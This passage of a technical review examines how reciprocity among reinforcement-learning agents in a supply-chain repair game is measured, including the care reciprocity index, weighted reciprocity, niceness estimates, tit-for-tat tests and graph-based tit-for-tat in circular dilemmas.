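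Aadland and Kolpin found that full sharing was more likely where users depended more on one another's cooperation. For example, a ditch whose first user was two miles from the stream instead of one was about 21 percentage points more likely to use it, other things being equal. This resembles the supply chain, where agent 1 works downstream because it needs agent 2. But full sharing was also more common where more of the irrigated land lay towards the far end of the ditch, which they attribute to ranchers there voting for the rule that lowered their own bills. The supply-chain agents have no vote, and an agent at the end of the line can influence the others only by repairing their centres or staying away.

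## How reciprocity is measured as a social outcome

Care direction can be 0 even in a group where nobody returns a favour. Bakker and colleagues therefore use a second number, care reciprocity (S), which compares the help each agent gives another with the help it gets back from that agent.

### Splitting the care matrix

Any square table of numbers is the sum of a symmetric part, whose entries for "i helps j" and "j helps i" are equal, and an antisymmetric part, whose entries are equal and opposite. If Cᵀ is the care matrix C with its rows and columns swapped, the two parts are

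C_sym = (C + Cᵀ)/2 and C_anti = (C − Cᵀ)/2

For each pair of agents, the first part contains the average of the help they give each other, and the second contains half the difference. If agent 2's help to agent 1 is 0.35 and agent 1's help to agent 2 is 0.25, the symmetric entries are both 0.30 and the antisymmetric ones are 0.05 and −0.05. S then compares the overall sizes of the two parts:

S = (‖C_sym‖ − ‖C_anti‖) / (‖C_sym‖ + ‖C_anti‖)

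The published formula has "C_sum" in the denominator, evidently a misprint. The bars stand for a norm, a single number for the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. S is 1 if all agents get back exactly what they give and 0 if the help in every pair goes only one way.

In the invented episode with 40 breakages, agents 2 and 1 repaired each other's centres 14 and 10 times respectively, and agents 4 and 3 did so 8 and 5 times. The Frobenius norms are 0.483 for the symmetric part and 0.088 for the antisymmetric part, so S = 0.69.

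Bakker and colleagues write the norm with a subscript 2, which for matrices usually means the spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector, but they don't say which norm they computed. The spectral norm gives S = 0.71 in the example, which is 10/14, the ratio for agents 1 and 2. When a group splits into separate pairs, this norm depends only on the largest entry in each part, so a less active pair can have no effect on the result. If agent 3 made no repairs for agent 4, and agent 4 made only four for agent 3, the spectral version would still be 0.71, while the Frobenius version would fall to 0.62. The Frobenius norm suits this purpose better, and S below uses it unless stated otherwise.

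S doesn't depend on whether the rows of the care matrix represent the helpers or the helped, because swapping them only changes the signs in C_anti. It doesn't depend on the total number of breakages either, because that number cancels out.

### Why S cannot be negative

The formula would give −1 for a purely antisymmetric matrix, but Bakker and colleagues note that S is never below 0 because the entries of C are never negative. The proof is short. If one agent gives another a and gets b back, then

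((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)² = ab

Adding this up over all the entries of the matrix gives

‖C_sym‖² − ‖C_anti‖² = Σ C(i,j) × C(j,i)

The right-hand side is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so the symmetric part is at least as large as the antisymmetric part, and S cannot be negative. S is exactly 0 when at least one agent in every pair gives the other nothing. Fagiolo (2007), in *Directed or Undirected?*, used the same expansion for an index that helps economists decide whether they can ignore the direction of links in a network. (S cannot be negative under the spectral norm either, since no entry of C_anti is larger in size than the matching entry of C_sym.)

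With only two agents, S reduces to a simple ratio. If a is the larger amount of help, both norms contain the same factor of √2/2, which cancels:

S = ((a + b) − (a − b)) / ((a + b) + (a − b)) = b/a

If one agent gives 0.4 and the other gives 0.1, S = 0.25.

Researchers on social behaviour already had a measure of this kind. *Quantifying social asymmetric structures* (2006) split tables of social interactions into the same two parts. Solanas, Leiva and Salafranca, in *Bias and standard error for social reciprocity measurements*, define the resulting index, Φ, as ‖C_anti‖²/‖C‖², which runs from 0 for perfect symmetry to 0.5 for entirely one-way help. S is Φ on a different scale:

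S = (√(1 − Φ) − √Φ) / (√(1 − Φ) + √Φ)

Any weakness of Φ is therefore likely to affect S as well.

### Help in a circle, and hardly any help

Suppose agent 1 helps agent 2, agent 2 helps agent 3, and agent 3 helps agent 1, all equally often. Everyone gives and receives the same amount, but S is 0 because no one helps the agent that helped it. The spectral version gives about 0.07 for this circle of three but 0 for a circle of four, so the small positive value doesn't show that it detects circular help. A low S therefore rules out balanced exchange within pairs, but not the longer loops covered in a later section.

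S can be high even when agents help each other very little. If agents 1 and 2 each repair the other's centre once per episode and there are no other repairs, S is 1. By the earlier estimate of about four points per breakage, a group that averages two repairs per episode earns between 8 and 24 points. A group that averages 37, as in the invented episode, earns between 148 and 164, even though its S is only 0.69.

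If an episode has no repairs, both norms are 0 and S is undefined (0/0). A single accidental repair makes S equal to 0. Plotting S from the start of training therefore requires a rule for episodes without repairs, and Bakker and colleagues don't give one.

### Unequal needs

An agent can repair its neighbour's centre only when that centre is broken. Suppose centre 1 breaks twenty times and centre 2 breaks ten times, and each agent repairs every breakage at the other's centre. S is then 0.5, although neither agent ever failed to make a repair.

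Something similar must happen in Supply Chain. Without self-repair, a centre's repairs and breakages differ by at most one. If two agents rely only on each other for repairs, S is therefore roughly the ratio of breakages at their centres, and also roughly the ratio of their incomes. In the late fork, agents 1 and 2 earned 135.7 and 116.7 points, so S for the pair would be about 0.86 if neither had any other helper.

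The share of breakages an agent repairs is also a poor measure of its willingness to help, because an agent that sets out immediately and one that waits a hundred steps can both repair nearly everything. How long a centre stays broken while its owner waits on the processing tile would be more informative. When centres can repair themselves, the share repaired becomes useful too, because a reluctant agent can leave them to do so.

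*Measuring social reciprocity*, by Solanas, Leiva and colleagues, proposes a standardised index that divides each agent's count by the total for its pair. This stops the busiest pair from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for unequal needs. In the example with twenty and ten repairs, the agents' shares would still be two thirds and one third.

### Chance and averages

A group looks less reciprocal than it is when its agents make few repairs. If two agents are equally willing to help and equally likely to make each repair, S averages only 0.50 over episodes with two repairs, 0.64 with ten and 0.79 with forty. Solanas and colleagues found the same kind of bias in Φ and recommend comparing a measured value with the value expected by chance. The bias can also distort comparisons between environments. Bakker and colleagues found a lower S when centres could mend themselves, but agents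 in that setting may also make fewer repairs, which would lower S even if they were just as willing to return help.

S can also be high by chance. If every entry in a large care matrix were an independent random number between 0 and 1, S would be about 0.45. A value of 0.45 is therefore weak evidence that agents help those who helped them.

Averaging care matrices across runs can make S too high. If agent 1 does all the helping in one run and agent 2 does it all in another, S is 0 in both, but the average of the two matrices is perfectly symmetric and gives S = 1. Researchers should therefore calculate S for each run before averaging. Bakker and colleagues print averaged care matrices for their branching networks, so calculating S from those matrices could give too high a value. They also report that S varied greatly between runs, even after training had settled.

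The care matrix also doesn't show whether help evens out across episodes, because it records one episode at a time. If all agents only ever help upstream, S is 0 in every episode. But the agents swap places at random, so after many episodes any two of them will have given each other about the same amount of help. Detecting this would require tracking the eight agents by name instead of by position.

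### Equal help without conditions

S depends only on how many repairs each agent made, so it can't show whether one agent would have stopped making repairs if the other had. Two agents that visit each other's centres on a fixed round can have the same S as two that play tit-for-tat.

Biologists distinguish returning help from "symmetry-based reciprocity", which the review *Reciprocity* describes as help that depends on traits partners share. In a supply chain, distance could be such a trait. If centres 1 and 2 are close together, each can help the other cheaply.

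*Dynamical Structure of a Traditional Amazonian Social Network* used sixteen weeks of records of who hosted whom for manioc beer to try to distinguish balanced hosting from invitations prompted by earlier ones. Families hosted their own hosts more often than distance or family characteristics could explain, which is the kind of balance S is designed to detect. Evidence that one invitation prompted another appeared only over three days or less, and only among distant and unrelated families, not close relatives. Stable preferences between particular families accounted for much of the remaining reciprocity.

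To measure conditional help, a study must either track the order of events or change an agent's partner. *SODE* (2026), a study of language-model agents, does both. One of its measures is how much more often an agent cooperates with a generous partner than with an exploitative one. The other is the probability that an agent cooperates after both players cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected. A strict tit-for-tat player scores 1 on the second measure and an unconditional cooperator scores 0, but a pair of either kind would have S = 1. The selfish-partner test in Supply Chain, covered in the next section, also changes the partner.

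### Mutual links in network science

Network scientists usually start with a simpler measure of reciprocity: the share of links that have a partner running the other way. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, point out that this share, r, rises by chance as a network gets denser. They correct it with

ρ = (r − ā) / (1 − ā)

where ā is the share of all possible links that exist. A positive ρ means more mutual links than chance would produce, and a negative ρ means fewer. In the circle of three agents, none of the links is mutual and half of the six possible links exist, so ρ is −1. For world trade in 2000 they found ρ = 0.95, because countries that exported to each other nearly always did so in both directions. Food webs had negative values.

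A link in this sense either exists or doesn't, so one repair in return for forty counts as full reciprocity. Squartini, Picciolo and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocity of weighted networks*, take amounts into account. They treat the smaller of the two amounts in each pair as reciprocated and the rest as one-way, which gives

r = Σ min(C(i,j), C(j,i)) / Σ C(i,j)

In the invented episode, ten of agent 2's fourteen repairs are matched by a repair in the other direction, as are all ten of agent 1's. Agents 3 and 4 have five matched repairs each, so r, the share of repairs that are matched, is 30/37 = 0.81. This share is easier to interpret than an S of 0.69.

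| Case | S | Matched share of help | Share of mutual links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented episode (14 and 10 repairs, 8 and 5 repairs) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Two agents giving 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Two agents making one repair each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three agents helping in a circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No repairs | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The matched share has most of the same difficulties with hard cases as S, and it needs a baseline too. In Squartini and colleagues' simplest random model, which fixes only the number of agents and the expected total, a network with 37 repairs among four agents would have an r of about 0.43. Correcting for this baseline in the same way as for ρ above gives 0.67 for the invented episode. Squartini and colleagues prefer a stricter model that also fixes how much each agent gives and receives, because some agents are more active than others.

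They go further and argue that symmetry is uninformative about reciprocity. In their example of an Everglades food web, each species passes on about as much energy as it takes in, but to different species from those it gets energy from. Of the four networks they compared closely, this was the most symmetric in its totals and the least reciprocal. Their objection is a good reason not to read S as a tendency to return favours, but S can still describe how evenly pairs of agents exchanged repairs in a given episode.

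### How nice an action is

All these measures count repairs equally, regardless of their value. If agents 1 and 2 exchange equal numbers of repairs, S is 1, even though agent 1 gains much more from each one (4.0 points versus 2.3, by the earlier estimates).

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, measured the benefit itself. They trained a selfish "innovator" alongside one or more "imitators", which lost reward when they were more or less nice than the innovator. The niceness of an action a by the innovator in situation s is

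n(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the imitator's expected discounted reward given only the innovator's situation, and Q(s,a) is its expected discounted reward given both the innovator's situation and action. A neural network learns both from experience. The niceness of a sequence of actions is a weighted sum in which recent actions count more, so the effect of an old offence fades.

They checked the estimates in Coins, a two-player game in which a player earns one point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Over 100 episodes, picking up the other player's coin had an average estimated niceness of −0.35, while picking up one's own coin or no coin was close to 0. In one episode they examined in detail, the network also gave lower values to moves towards the other player's coin. In Supply Chain, such an estimate could credit an agent for walking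 towards a broken centre, whereas the care matrix records only the completed repair.

Niceness shows whether an action was better or worse for the other agent than the usual alternatives, so it is a poor measure of the total amount of help. V is the average of Q over the actions the innovator might take, so the average niceness of its actions in any situation is 0 if the estimates are accurate. A neighbour that always comes to repair a centre scores close to 0 for doing so, because the owner already expects it. A failure to come would score well below 0.

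The imitator evaluates its own actions with a network trained on the innovator's, which works only if both have the same choices, observations and rewards. Eccles and colleagues say their method does not apply to asymmetric games. Supply Chain is asymmetric, so each position would probably need its own estimates.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) adds up such effects in an "influence balance", a running score of the net influence between two agents. Because the score changes at every step, it can show which agent currently owes the other help, which S can't.

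Eccles and colleagues measured responsiveness separately in Clean Up by training another network to predict each agent's next action and using it to estimate how strongly one agent influenced another. When imitators matched a hand-written measure of river cleaning, the innovator's influence on them was 0.97, and their influence on the innovator was 0.30. When they matched a learned measure of niceness, the figures were 0.35 and 0.21. The imitators responded less strongly with the learned measure, but influence still ran mostly in the expected direction, from innovator to imitators.

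### What to report together

Reciprocity and performance can move in opposite directions. When Bakker and colleagues placed the centres further apart, reciprocity (S) rose while group reward fell. Neither group reward nor efficiency shows who did the repairs.

For this reason, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports together the total reward, how evenly the agents share it, the total work they do for the public good, and how evenly they share that work. The last measure would be 1 for the circle of three, where S is 0.

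| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do pairs of agents exchange equal amounts of help? | Care reciprocity (S) |
| What share of the help has a match in the other direction? | Weighted reciprocity (r) |
| Does help go towards the source or the sink? | Care direction (D) |
| Do all agents do their part of the repair work? | Evenness of labour |
| Did an action leave another agent better off than expected? | Niceness |
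| How well does the supply chain work? | Group reward and efficiency |
| Would an agent stop helping if its partner did? | A test with a changed partner |

The most useful data to publish from an experiment like Supply Chain are each run's care matrix in raw counts, the number of breakages at each centre and how long each centre stayed broken. Readers could use the counts to calculate S, r and D, see when an S of 1 is based on two repairs, and look for circles. Individual rewards should be published too, because a group total can hide an agent like the one in the early fork whose centre nobody repaired. If there is space for only a few summary numbers, S should appear with its chance value, the number of repairs and the name of the norm.

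## Whether the help is conditional on being helped

In direct reciprocity, each agent helps the other only as long as the other helps in return. Equal numbers of repairs don't establish this, because two agents can exchange them without either responding to what the other does. Bakker and colleagues gave one agent a partner that never helped, and concluded after this test that their agents had learned direct reciprocity.

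### Tit-for-tat

The biologist Robert Trivers introduced the idea in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), with a model of how natural selection can work against cheaters, which accept help and don't return it. The review *Reciprocity* attributes to Trivers a definition in which the help must cost the giver something and benefit only the recipient, and the giver must direct it at partners that will give something back.

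Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy of this kind. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Robert Axelrod invited scientists to submit strategies for two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*). In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton suggested that the strategy could apply to many species, provided that partners meet repeatedly.

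Repetition matters because it can remove the advantage of defecting against tit-for-tat. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier and a chance w of another round after each one, two tit-for-tat players get 3 points each per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w) each. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 4 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + w/(1 − w). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4/(1 − w²). Neither strategy does better than tit-for-tat if w is at least 1/3.

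Leimar and McNamara also point out that a player that always cooperates does as well against tit-for-tat as another tit-for-tat player does, so when everyone cooperates, being able to stop gives no advantage. The same should be true in Supply Chain once all eight agents in the population have learned to help, because an agent that never meets a refusal earns the same whether or not it would respond to one. If the trained agents do help conditionally, they must have learned to do so earlier, while some partners still refused, or for some reason other than punishing refusals.

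### When the partner's self-interest is enough

Connor (1995), in *The Benefits of Mutualism*, distinguishes two ways in which one organism can benefit another without being robbed. A by-product benefit is a side effect of something an organism does for itself. An investment is a costly act that an organism performs for another because it tends to bring a return. Combining them gives three kinds of mutual benefit:

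| Kind | What one side provides | What the other provides | Can a partner cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product mutualism | By-product | By-product | No |
| Pseudo-reciprocity | Investment | By-product | No |
| Reciprocity | Investment | Investment | Usually |

Animals that join a flock for safety also make their neighbours safer, which is by-product mutualism. Connor introduced the term pseudo-reciprocity in 1986 for cases where one animal invests in another's selfish behaviour. For example, an animal may call others to food because feeding alone is dangerous. The others come to eat, and their presence protects the caller. They aren't repaying the caller, and they would gain nothing by staying away.

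The greater honeyguide, an African bird, invests in a similar way by leading people to bees' nests. The people open the nests for honey, and the bird eats the comb they leave behind. In a Kenyan study that Connor cites, the birds could get into 96% of the nests only after people had opened them.

Agents 3 and 4 in the supply chain closely fit the description of pseudo-reciprocity. Agent 4's repairs to centre 3 are a by-product of its own need for units, while agent 3's repairs to centre 4 are an investment in getting agent 4 to keep coming.

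Leimar and McNamara use "reciprocity" more strictly, for exchanges in which a partner could gain immediately by cheating and the other side limits cheating by withholding help. Agent 4 barely meets the first condition. It gives up almost nothing by repairing centre 3, and doing so restores its own supply, so withholding the repair would mainly harm agent 4 itself.

This confusion dates back to when Trivers proposed the theory. According to Leimar and McNamara, both of his animal examples would now count as pseudo-reciprocity. One was a large fish that refrains from eating the small fish that cleans it, because it will need cleaning again. Only his third example, human beings, involved reciprocity in the strict sense.

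### The selfish-partner test

Bakker and colleagues define tit-for-tat in Supply Chain as repairing another agent's centre if and only if that agent does the same in return. To test for it, they put four fully trained agents in one game. The agent at centre 3 had trained with self-repair, which meant that broken centres mended themselves after ten steps on average, so it had never learned to repair anyone else's. The agents at centres 1, 2 and 4 had trained without self-repair and had learned to help. If the test followed the paper's general rule for such experiments, self-repair was off during it.

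They compared the resulting care matrix with that of a group in which all four agents had learned to help. In that group, agents 3 and 4 repaired each other's centres. As expected from its training, the selfish agent 3 did not repair centre 4. More interestingly, agent 4 stopped repairing centre 3.

Bakker and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned that giving care is worthwhile only if the other agent returns it, "and thus if their own processing center is also being cared for". They don't report how many episodes or separately trained groups the test covered.

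### From the result to tit-for-tat

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Agent 4 regularly repairs centre 3 when agent 3 is a helpful agent.
2. Agent 4 does not repair centre 3 when agent 3 is selfish.
3. Agent 4 follows the same policy in both cases.
4. The only difference that matters to agent 4 is whether agent 3 helps it.
5. Agent 4 therefore helps agent 3 only if agent 3 helps in return.

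The care matrices support the first two steps. The third is reasonable because the test came after training, so agent 4 was reacting to a new situation with a policy it already had. The fourth step is weak because replacing agent 3 also changed the condition of centre 4 and may have changed how often anyone stood on the processing tile at centre 3. Bakker and colleagues do not discuss either alternative explanation, but both follow from the rules of the game.

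Agent 4 might follow a simpler rule and repair upstream only when its own centre works. This would make sense because an agent with a broken centre cannot process the units that an upstream repair would send it. The rule also requires no information about agent 3. In the test, centre 4 would break after four units on average. Agent 3 would not repair it, and agents 1 and 2 had little reason to, so under this rule agent 4 would stop helping for the rest of the episode.

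Tit-for-tat predicts almost exactly the same behaviour as the own-centre rule. Agent 3 cannot refuse help until centre 4 breaks, so a tit-for-tat player would keep repairing centre 3 until then. When centre 4 breaks, agent 3 starts refusing, and under the own-centre rule agent 4 stops helping at the same moment. Centre 3 has a 25% chance of breaking with each unit, so under the own-centre rule agent 4 would make at most about one repair per episode before that point. A tit-for-tat player might make one more before it registered the refusal, so the care matrix could hardly distinguish the two.

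Bakker and colleagues' account of training favours the own-centre rule. They write that agent 2 learned that repairing centre 1 benefits it only when it can process units itself, and that agent 3 learned that agent 4 makes repairs only when centre 4 works. Agents would also have had constant practice with this rule because their centres kept breaking, whereas refusals presumably became rare once all the agents had learned to help.

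In the late fork, about 58 units went down each branch, so agents 3 and 4 would both have profited from trading repairs. Tit-for-tat doesn't require goods to flow between partners, but these two agents, which had no such flow between them, formed no reciprocal pair. This is not conclusive, since such a trade is hard to discover when the first repair earns nothing. It does suggest that the upstream agent's importance as a supplier accounted for much of the help in the chain.

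**Agent 3 may not have been there to help.** If the selfish agent 3 wandered off while its centre was broken, agent 4 could not have repaired it alone, and the care matrix would not show agent 4's failed visits. This seems less likely than the first explanation, because an agent used to centres that repair themselves within about ten steps has good reason to wait on its tile. But agent 3 had also never needed to be there for a repair to succeed. A record of where both agents stood would settle this.

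Care reciprocity (S) cannot rule out that agent 4 visits its neighbours' centres on a fixed round regardless of what happens. The test counts against this possibility, because such an agent would have kept making repairs unless agent 3 was missing from its tile.

### Does a reliable cue count as reciprocity?

A defender of the original conclusion could reply that the own-centre rule is how these agents carry out tit-for-tat. In the ordinary game, centre 4 works only if another agent keeps repairing it, and in this group agent 3 does the repairs, so the state of the centre is a good indication of whether agent 3 has been helping. *Reciprocity* rejects the view that reciprocators must calculate costs and benefits, noting that people rarely do so when they return favours. Leimar and McNamara likewise expect real organisms to rely on simple rules that work reasonably well in a complicated world.

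This is a fair point about the ordinary game, where both rules produce the same exchange of repairs. But they produce different behaviour when something other than agent 3 determines whether centre 4 works. Calling both rules tit-for-tat would hide this difference, which matters for predicting what the agents will do in new circumstances.

A rule that does respond to the partner looks different. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, modelled players on a network who each play a Prisoner's Dilemma with all their neighbours. When a neighbour exploits a cooperator, the cooperator stops playing with that neighbour for a random number of rounds, then tries again. Meanwhile it carries on with its other neighbours. If players look far enough ahead, a cooperator does best to remain one when

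r > 1 + (k / k_C) × P / (1 − P)

Here r is the benefit of a cooperative act divided by its cost, k is the number of neighbours the player has, and k_C is how many of them cooperate. P is the long-run chance that a neighbour who always defects will exploit the player in a given round. If one neighbour in four cooperates and P is 0.1, r must exceed about 1.44. Without breaks from play, P would be 1 and no benefit would be large enough.

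In that model, breaking off benefits the cooperator because it avoids the loss from helping an exploiter. But while agent 4's own centre works, refusing to repair centre 3 would cut off agent 4's own supply. Punishing agent 3 this way could be worthwhile only if it made agent 3 more helpful later.

### An experiment that would decide

The selfish-partner test changed agent 3's behaviour and the state of centre 4 together. Separating them gives four cases:

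| | Agent 3 helps | Agent 3 never helps |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 4 works | Both rules predict help | Own-centre rule predicts help; tit-for-tat predicts none |
| Centre 4 stays broken | Own-centre rule predicts no help; tit-for-tat predicts help | Both rules predict no help |

Bakker and colleagues compared the top-left and bottom-right cases, but the two rules predict the same behaviour in both. The top-right case would distinguish them. Experimenters could keep agent 3 selfish but have the simulation repair centre 4 whenever it broke, then see whether agent 4 resumed repairing centre 3. If it did, its help would not depend on agent 3's help. If it did not, even though its own centre worked and units had stopped arriving, tit-for-tat would be much more plausible.

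The outside repairs should come after about the same delay as agent 3's usually did, so that agent 4 sees a familiar pattern of breakdowns. The experimenters should also hold agent 3 on its processing tile whenever centre 3 is broken, to rule out the second rival explanation. They should count agent 4's visits as well as its completed repairs. An occasional visit would be compatible with conditional help, since Dercole and colleagues' cooperators return to check on a neighbour that exploited them.

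The bottom-left case is harder to arrange, because agent 3 has to keep attempting repairs that fail. It would show whether agent 4 rewards the attempt itself or only a working centre.

A test of agent 3 might reveal even more, because repairing centre 4 brings it no units and so its repairs depend more on what its partner does. In this test, the selfish agent would own centre 4, and the simulation would repair centre 3 after the usual delays to keep units coming. If a helpful agent 3 gradually stopped repairing centre 4, it would be responding to its partner rather than to a breakdown of its own centre.

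Biologists have used another design, in which the same animals choose between two possible recipients. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues on flycatchers, small birds that join their neighbours in attacking predators near a nest. Each of 32 pairs could help either a pair that had helped them before or a pair that had not, both with an owl nearby. Thirty went to their former helpers, two stayed at their own nest, and none went to the other pair. Leimar and McNamara are cautious about calling this reciprocity, because birds that join an attack late run less risk and benefit from driving the predator out of the area. That may explain why the birds joined in, but it doesn't readily explain why all 30 pairs that did so chose their former helpers.

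The supply network that splits and rejoins would allow a similar test, because agent 4 needs units from only one of centres 2 and 3. The experimenters could let agent 2 repair centre 4 several times while agent 3 refused, then break centres 2 and 3 together, with centre 4 working and both owners on their tiles. With the two centres equally far from agent 4, the own-centre rule would give it no reason to prefer either. If agent 4 consistently favoured agent 2, whichever centre agent 2 owned, that would be good evidence that agent 4 was responding to past help.

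The help could also involve both reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity. *New paper* (2023), a researcher's blog post on the subject, calls the choice between them a false dichotomy because they almost always occur together. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, a study of superb starlings, makes a similar case. Pseudo-reciprocity is hard to reject in the wild because researchers can always think of another by-product benefit, such as future access to mates or breeding positions. But an animal that gains from its partner's survival can still gain more by favouring partners that have helped it. The two are easier to separate in a simulation, because the experimenters know every source of reward and can repair a centre without involving any agent. They could measure how much of agent 4's help depends on its own centre and how much on agent 3's behaviour.

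### What depends on the answer

If agent 4 follows the own-centre rule, agent 3 can exploit it whenever someone else maintains centre 4. For example, a maintenance crew assigned to centre 4 would restore agent 4's help without agent 3 having to help in return. Self-repair has much the same effect, which would explain why it made help flow mostly upstream. If agent 4 followed tit-for-tat instead, the crew would make no difference until agent 3 started to help.

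The remedy for a pair that has stopped cooperating would also differ. An operator who believed in tit-for-tat might replace or retrain agent 3. Under the own-centre rule, mending centre 4 once would restart agent 4's repairs, but the agent would stop when the centre next broke, after four more units on average.

The own-centre rule also doesn't depend on who repaired agent 4's centre. If agent 1 did the work, agent 4 would still go and help agent 3.

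## Help that returns through a third agent

Help can pass along a line of agents if each agent responds to help from one neighbour by helping a different one. If the line closes into a circle, every helper gets something back, even though care reciprocity (S) is 0. Supply Chain agents don't depend on circles, because any of them can walk to any broken centre. In many other networks, an agent can help the next one but not the one that helped it, so tit-for-tat between two agents is impossible.

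### Circular dilemmas

Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, define a "circular sequential social dilemma" for such cases. ("Sequential" means that cooperating takes many small actions instead of one choice.) Let d(i,j) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which agent i cooperates with agent j, and let G(k) be agent k's expected discounted reward. At least three agents stand in a circle, where agent k can help agent k+1 and the last agent can help the first. Four conditions hold for every agent k:

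1. G(k) does not depend on d(k+1,k). The agent that k helps cannot help k back.
2. G(k) rises with d(k−1,k). Agent k gains when the agent before it helps.
3. G(k) falls with d(k,k+1). Helping the next agent costs k something.
4. ∂G(k)/∂d(k,k+1) + ∂G(k+1)/∂d(k,k+1) > 0 for at least some levels of cooperation. The next agent gains more from the help than k loses by giving it.

Supply Chain fails the first condition because any agent can repair any centre. It also fails the third wherever an agent gains at least as much as it loses by repairing a supplier's centre.

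Le Gléau and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with four agents, A to D, in which the first unit of a good is worth 4 to its owner, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. Suppose, using invented quantities, that A has four units of a good and B has none. If A gives B one unit, A loses 1 and B gains 4. With a second unit, A loses 2 and B gains 3. With a third, A would lose 3 and B would gain only 2. A already has enough of what B could spare, so B can't usefully repay A. But B can help C in the same way, C can help D, and D can help A.

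If every agent passes two units to the next, each gives up 3 points and receives 7. An agent that keeps its goods while the others give still receives 7 points, and an agent that gives alone loses 3. When one agent drops out, the other three may be able to form a smaller, less profitable circle.

Ordinary tit-for-tat fails when help can return only through a third agent. B helps C, then checks what C has done for B. C has no way to help B directly, but B can't distinguish this from a refusal, so B stops helping C.

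### Tit-for-tat on a graph

Le Gléau and colleagues built agents for these dilemmas that use a hand-written rule to choose among trained policies. Before the game, the agents train policies for different sets of partners by playing among themselves. Each policy maximises a weighted sum of all agents' rewards, with a weight of 1 for the agents it should benefit and 0 for the rest. One policy might collect rewards for agents 1 and 2, and another for agent 1 alone. The amount of training grows quickly with the number of agents, since four agents have 16 possible sets of weights and ten have 1024.

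During the game, each agent has to work out who is helping whom, and it does this from the value estimates that come with the policies. Let Q_j(s,a) be the estimated value of action a in situation s to an agent i that also counts j's reward, and Q_i(s,a) its value to an agent i that counts only its own. V_j(s) and V_i(s) are the corresponding values of the situation before the action. The help that i is giving j is then

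[Q_j(s,a) − Q_i(s,a)] / [V_j(s) − V_i(s)]

with negative results set to 0. The agent moves its running estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, so half of any change registers after about seven steps. A similar comparison of values estimates who could help whom in the first place.

The agent then decides how much to help each of the others:

1. It compares what every other agent has given, to anyone, with what that agent has received, and narrows its own link to any agent that has given too little.
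2. It limits its total help according to how much help it has received, from anyone.
3. It treats the links as pipes of different widths and calculates the largest flow that could leave it and come back round to it. (It does this by redirecting all links that lead back to itself to an exit, which turns the task into a standard maximum-flow problem.)
4. It helps each agent by the amount that this flow sends there.

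If D stops helping A in the circle of four, only C can punish D. But D cannot help C, so C would not learn of the change from its own dealings with D. Under the graph-based rule, C stops helping D in response. To do this, C must be able to observe how D treats A.

The adjustments in the first two steps use a smoothed form of tit-for-tat, with some generosity added:

new level = α × old level + (1 − α) × [r + (1 − r) × level received]

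Here α makes the agent slow to react and r is the generosity. *Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a companion paper by Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues that involves no learning, proved that this rule can start cooperation in a circle from zero. If all agents begin at the same level, each always receives what it gives, and the formula multiplies the shortfall from full cooperation by α + (1 − α)(1 − r) at every step. With α = 0.6 and r = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.88, so agents that start at 0 reach 72% of full cooperation after ten steps and 92% after twenty. With r = 0, the multiplier is 1, so agents that start at 0 never cooperate.

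A constantly generous agent loses a lot to one that gives nothing, because its help settles at r and the defector gets 30% of full help indefinitely. The two papers therefore also use a version in which r shrinks whenever an agent gives more than it gets. Help to a permanent defector then falls to zero if r shrinks fast enough.

### The Collect game

In the Collect game, each of four agents collects coins in its own room. Each agent has a colour and gets 2 points when anyone picks up a coin of that colour. An agent loses 1 point for picking up a coin of another colour. The experimenters choose which colours appear in which rooms, and so decide who can help whom. In the bilateral version, the agents form two pairs, and each agent's room contains its partner's coins. In the circular version, agent 1's room contains only agent 2's coins, agent 2's room only agent 3's, and so on round to agent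 1.

Le Gléau and colleagues used three measures:

- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step when all agents follow the same method.
- Incentive-compatibility is how much more an agent earns by always helping than by never helping, when the other three follow the method. A positive figure means that cooperating with them pays.
- Safety is how much an agent gains or loses by following the method instead of never helping, when the other three never help. A large negative figure means that defectors can exploit it.

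The results below are multiplied by 100. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the averages cover five runs, or three for the agents that detected help on their own.

| Agents | Efficiency, bilateral | Efficiency, circular | Incentive-compatibility, circular | Safety, circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
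| Always helpful | 67.8 | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |
| Graph-based, detecting help itself | 59.9 | 57.9 | −16.0 | −14.1 |

Ordinary tit-for-tat works in pairs but fails in the circle, as expected. The graph-based version does almost as well there as agents that always help, and unlike them, it resists exploitation.

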